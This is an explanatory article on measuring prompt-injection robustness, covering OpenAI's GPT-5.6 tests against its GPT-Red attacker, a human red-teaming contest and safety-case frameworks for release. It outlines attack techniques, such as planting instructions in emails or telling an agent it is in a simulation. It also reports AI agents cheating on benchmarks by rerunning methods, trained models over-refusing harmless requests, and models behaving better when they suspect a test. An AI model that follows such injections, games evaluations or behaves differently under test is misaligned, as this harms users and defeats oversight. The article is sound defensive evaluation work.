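OpenAI used several of these distances when it tested GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It ranked injections from GPT-Red, the attacker it built through self-play, by how often they beat a defender in repeated trials. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back from training one dataset from each main domain, such as web search, and the whole coding-agent domain.

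Two more tests used scenarios from a public contest held in late 2025. In one, GPT-Red wrote new attacks against the finished model and could test drafts on it. In the other, OpenAI replayed attacks that people had written for the contest.

| Test | Attacks that beat GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and coding | 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test |
| Fresh attacks by GPT-Red | under 4% |
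| Stored attacks written by people | 0% |

In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6's system card, the document that describes its safety tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the new average failure rates for indirect injections as 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% for the Sol, Terra and Luna versions, far above Sol's 0.05% for direct ones. GPT-5.6's failure rate ranges from almost zero to almost half, depending on the test. The high failure rates come from attacks that OpenAI selected for their strength or from unfamiliar tasks. Some of those failures may also be grading errors, which OpenAI says can keep any model from a perfect score.

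Splitting the attacks by strength makes a harder test than splitting them at random. Resistance on the held-out sets also rose during training. Because the test stayed the same, this rise is the best evidence that training against weak attacks helped against strong ones. However, GPT-5.6 was learning many other things at the same time, and some of those may also have helped.

### One attacker for training and testing

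GPT-Red wrote the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on, wrote the stronger attacks held back for testing, and ran the fresh exercise. If GPT-5.6 had learned to recognise a feature shared by GPT-Red's attacks, it would do well on all of these tests, but an attacker using different methods could still succeed much more than 4% of the time.

GPT-Red had also never trained against GPT-5.6. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against their own finished model, the attacker got steadily better at breaking it. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 would be more informative than testing it again with the old GPT-Red.

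In other ways the exercise favoured the attacker. GPT-Red could practise on the exact model it was attacking, and OpenAI left out the filters and monitoring that protect its products, so a real attacker would probably do worse on any one attempt. But a real attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has a 4% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success.

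OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had some robustness training but none against a strong automated attacker. Resistance to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning was 5.2% for GPT-5.1 and 95.9% for GPT-5.6. An attacker that specialised in them produced these attacks, and five of the six benchmarks in the comparison consist of attacks by OpenAI's own trained attackers. GPT-5.6 is also several versions newer than GPT-5.1, so the comparison can't separate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks from the effects of other changes.

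The Hacker News (2026) reports a closer comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on direct injections one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. But OpenAI had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5. To isolate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks, OpenAI would have to train GPT-5.6 twice, once with them and once without, and it has run such comparisons only on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's paper also lists over-refusal among its measurements but gives no results, so readers can't tell whether the extra resistance made the model less useful.

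### People attacking thirteen models

The security company Gray Swan ran the contest that supplied the human attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks. Contestants planted instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material the agent read. An attack usually counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. The organisers concealed the models' names so that contestants couldn't single out a company whose models they expected to be easy or hard to attack.

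Every model failed some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, failing in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, failing in 8.5% of about 19,600. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so a longer contest would probably have produced more. By the end, people had successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The rates depend heavily on what the organisers counted. Contestants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and every attempt they didn't submit counted as a failure. Across all models, the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The concealment rule also lowers the rates. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed the check on the final reply, compared with about half of Gemini's. Counting every harmful action would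 raise the rates to roughly 2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16% for Gemini, and a developer worried about deleted files would want those figures.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. That seems too strong, because the averages include the failed experiments that led to a working attack, and someone who already has that attack will do much better than average.

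The organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A stored collection is therefore a hard test only if its attacks have beaten robust models. A model that failed on all of those 44 attacks and resisted everything else in the collection would still score 98%.

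OpenAI's perfect result on stored human attacks is weak evidence for the same reason. People wrote the attacks for models available in 2025, most of which ran without extended reasoning, and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI tested at a high reasoning setting. Even with GPT-5.1 as the defender, people had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios. Stored attacks are also unreliable. When the contest replayed them, many failed against the same model they had originally beaten. Human attackers may be the least like what GPT-5.6 saw in training, but they would have to attack GPT-5.6 itself to provide a strong test.

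The contest also provided little evidence that more capable models are safer. Scores on a graduate-level science test had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with attack success. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The differences between companies' models were more consistent, which suggests that training methods matter more for robustness than general ability does.

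### Optimising some benchmarks and testing on another

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), part of an Anthropic research programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied an extreme case of choosing training methods by their test scores. They gave AI agents up to 48 hours to invent training methods that would correct one fault in a small language model, such as giving in to jailbreaks or obeying prompt injections. A separate program calculated the scores, and the agents could see the results on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions. The researchers also held back one further benchmark that the agents did not know about.

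The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If the untrained model scores $b$ on a benchmark, the trained model scores $s$ and a perfect score is 1, the share is

$$c = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ shares and takes the $n$-th root, so an agent couldn't win by fitting only one benchmark. A method that achieves 0.6 on each of three benchmarks gets 0.6, while one that achieves 0.9 on two and 0 on the third gets 0, although both have an ordinary average of 0.6.

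The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults studied. For jailbreaks, that benchmark used an unfamiliar family of attacks and a different kind of judge. For injections, it tested agents that use tools instead of text tasks.

When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others. In one run on injections, the winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on the benchmark the agents could see. On two others it achieved 2% and −12%, meaning the model got worse on the second. The researchers also had three teams of agents each work on a different jailbreak benchmark. All three teams raised their own score, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on the benchmarks they hadn't seen. A developer who always uses the same test set could go years without noticing that its gains don't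 carry over.

Optimising for one benchmark, HarmBench, also favoured refusal. The methods that the researchers rejected for over-refusal typically achieved 80% of the possible improvement on it, compared with 29% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

The check on general ability was much less sensitive. It used 200 to 300 questions per test, and a method failed only if the model's score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. With the chosen method, the model's score for following detailed instructions fell on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but the method passed the check every time. Users would probably notice a loss of that size. A test of usefulness needs enough questions to detect the smallest loss the developer would care about.

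A hidden benchmark is also no longer an independent test once it influences a choice. Chen and colleagues used theirs to pick among the leading methods, so they needed another test for the winner. They used Petri, a tool with which one model invents scenarios and probes another over several turns. In its audits of prompt injection, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 8.7 out of 10, the model trained with a mid-ranked method scored 2.5, and the model trained with the winning method scored 2.1. The mid-ranked method achieved almost all of the improvement, and the winner's further gains on the benchmarks added little, although the researchers audited only four methods per fault.

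Repeated testing can produce a pass by luck. Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent reran the same method hoping for a better score. Developers can get a lucky pass without meaning to cheat if they retrain a model until it passes. A model with a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent tries.

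Anthropic saw a related problem when it trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to one of its safety tests. The model's failure rate fell on that test but not in held-out automated audits. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-hidden test can mislead if the model behaves better when it suspects that someone is testing it. Suppose a model falls for 1% of attacks when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of the developer's scenarios, the measured rate is

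$$0.8\times1\% + 0.2\times10\% = 2.8\%.$$

If only 10% of real situations arouse that suspicion, the rate in use is 9.1%, more than three times as high.

A good model should recognise a prompt injection, so it can be hard to tell whether the model noticed the attack itself or signs that the scenario was artificial. In several of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6 notes in its reasoning that a tool's output contains an injection, then ignores the injection. This is the right behaviour if the injection itself was suspicious. If the model reacted to an implausible company name or an oddly empty inbox, it may miss the same attack in a real inbox. A developer can check by placing identical attacks in an artificial scenario and in a copy of a real working session, then comparing the success rates.

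The contest gives only weak evidence on this. Its coding scenarios came from real coding sessions and should have been the least recognisable as tests, but attacks succeeded least often in them, at 2.5% compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that realistic sessions may look more like the models' safety training. The scenarios also differed in their goals and in how much effort attackers put into them, so the comparison doesn't rule out that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

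Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model less careful, and an attacker can exploit this by telling the model that nothing is real. In the contest's most widely successful group of attacks, attackers told the agent that it was in a simulation. Slight variations on one text worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Anthropic has tried to reduce the problem in two ways. It made Petri's scenarios more realistic in version 2.0, and when Chen and colleagues moved on to larger models, they rejected any training method that made a model more likely to recognise an evaluation. That precaution was especially important because the agents in those experiments were optimising the Petri score itself. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. This shows how well an agent can improve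 the score, but the score no longer comes from a held-out test.

### From a test result to a release decision

A success rate can't tell a developer whether to release a model unless the developer has already decided how low it needs to be. In the UK, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
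2. List the safeguards, including those that keep people out of the system and those that keep the protection up to date.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting it or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Stating the requirement first matters because a developer who already has the result can nearly always find a requirement that it meets.

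A safety case then connects the evidence to the decision to release a model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. Google DeepMind intends to justify releases with such cases, for example by arguing that the model can't do enough harm to need strong safeguards, or that its safeguards are good enough.

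*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which the AI Security Institute wrote with several collaborators, works through the second kind for an imaginary developer. Red-teamers first estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. They may test account checks, refusals and classifiers separately and then combine the results. A second model, of risk and not of language, estimates how many people would give up in the face of that effort and how much harm the rest could do. In its simplest form, the expected increase in successful misuse is

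$$\Delta = N \times q \times u,$$

where $N$ is the number of people who would try, $q$ is the share who would persist long enough to get through, and $u$ is how much the model's help raises each one's chance of success.

Suppose 1,000 people a year would try, and the developer has set a limit of one additional success a year. Testing shows that getting past the safeguards takes about 40 hours. If 2% of people would persist that long and the model's help raises their chance of success by 10 percentage points, the expected increase is two additional successes a year, and the developer shouldn't release the model. If stronger safeguards cut the share who would persist long enough to 0.5%, the expected increase falls to 0.5 a year, which is within the limit.

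Red-teaming can provide the 40-hour figure, but the number of people and their persistence have to be estimated much more roughly, and they affect the answer just as much. The calculation also assumes that each person has to defeat the safeguards alone. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, that assumption fails and $q$ rises sharply.

For this reason, the developer in the AI Security Institute's example safety case, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, keeps estimating the risk after release through continuous testing or a bounty programme. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes how it offers the model. It has to foresee the problem early enough to act. The example allows one month, which it describes as an arbitrary placeholder for the time a developer conservatively expects to need.

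OpenAI's percentages for GPT-5.6 can't be used directly in such a calculation because, as TechRepublic points out, they measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product. A bank deciding whether to let an agent built on GPT-5.6 read customers' emails would also need to know how many hostile emails to expect, how much skill and time a working attack takes, and what the agent could do before someone stopped it.

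Outside testers can attack in ways that a developer's own tools would miss, and they have less reason to want a good result, but they are rarely fully independent. Anthropic proposed the 2025 contest, several of the companies with models in it helped design the scenarios, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. Hiding the models' names and releasing the test environments limit how much these ties could have influenced the results.

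*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026, in *Fortune*) describes a larger successor that opened in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan also runs private tests for leading developers, sometimes on models without their usual guardrails, using vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements. The top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do red-teaming, because attacking an agent takes much more technical skill than tricking a chatbot.
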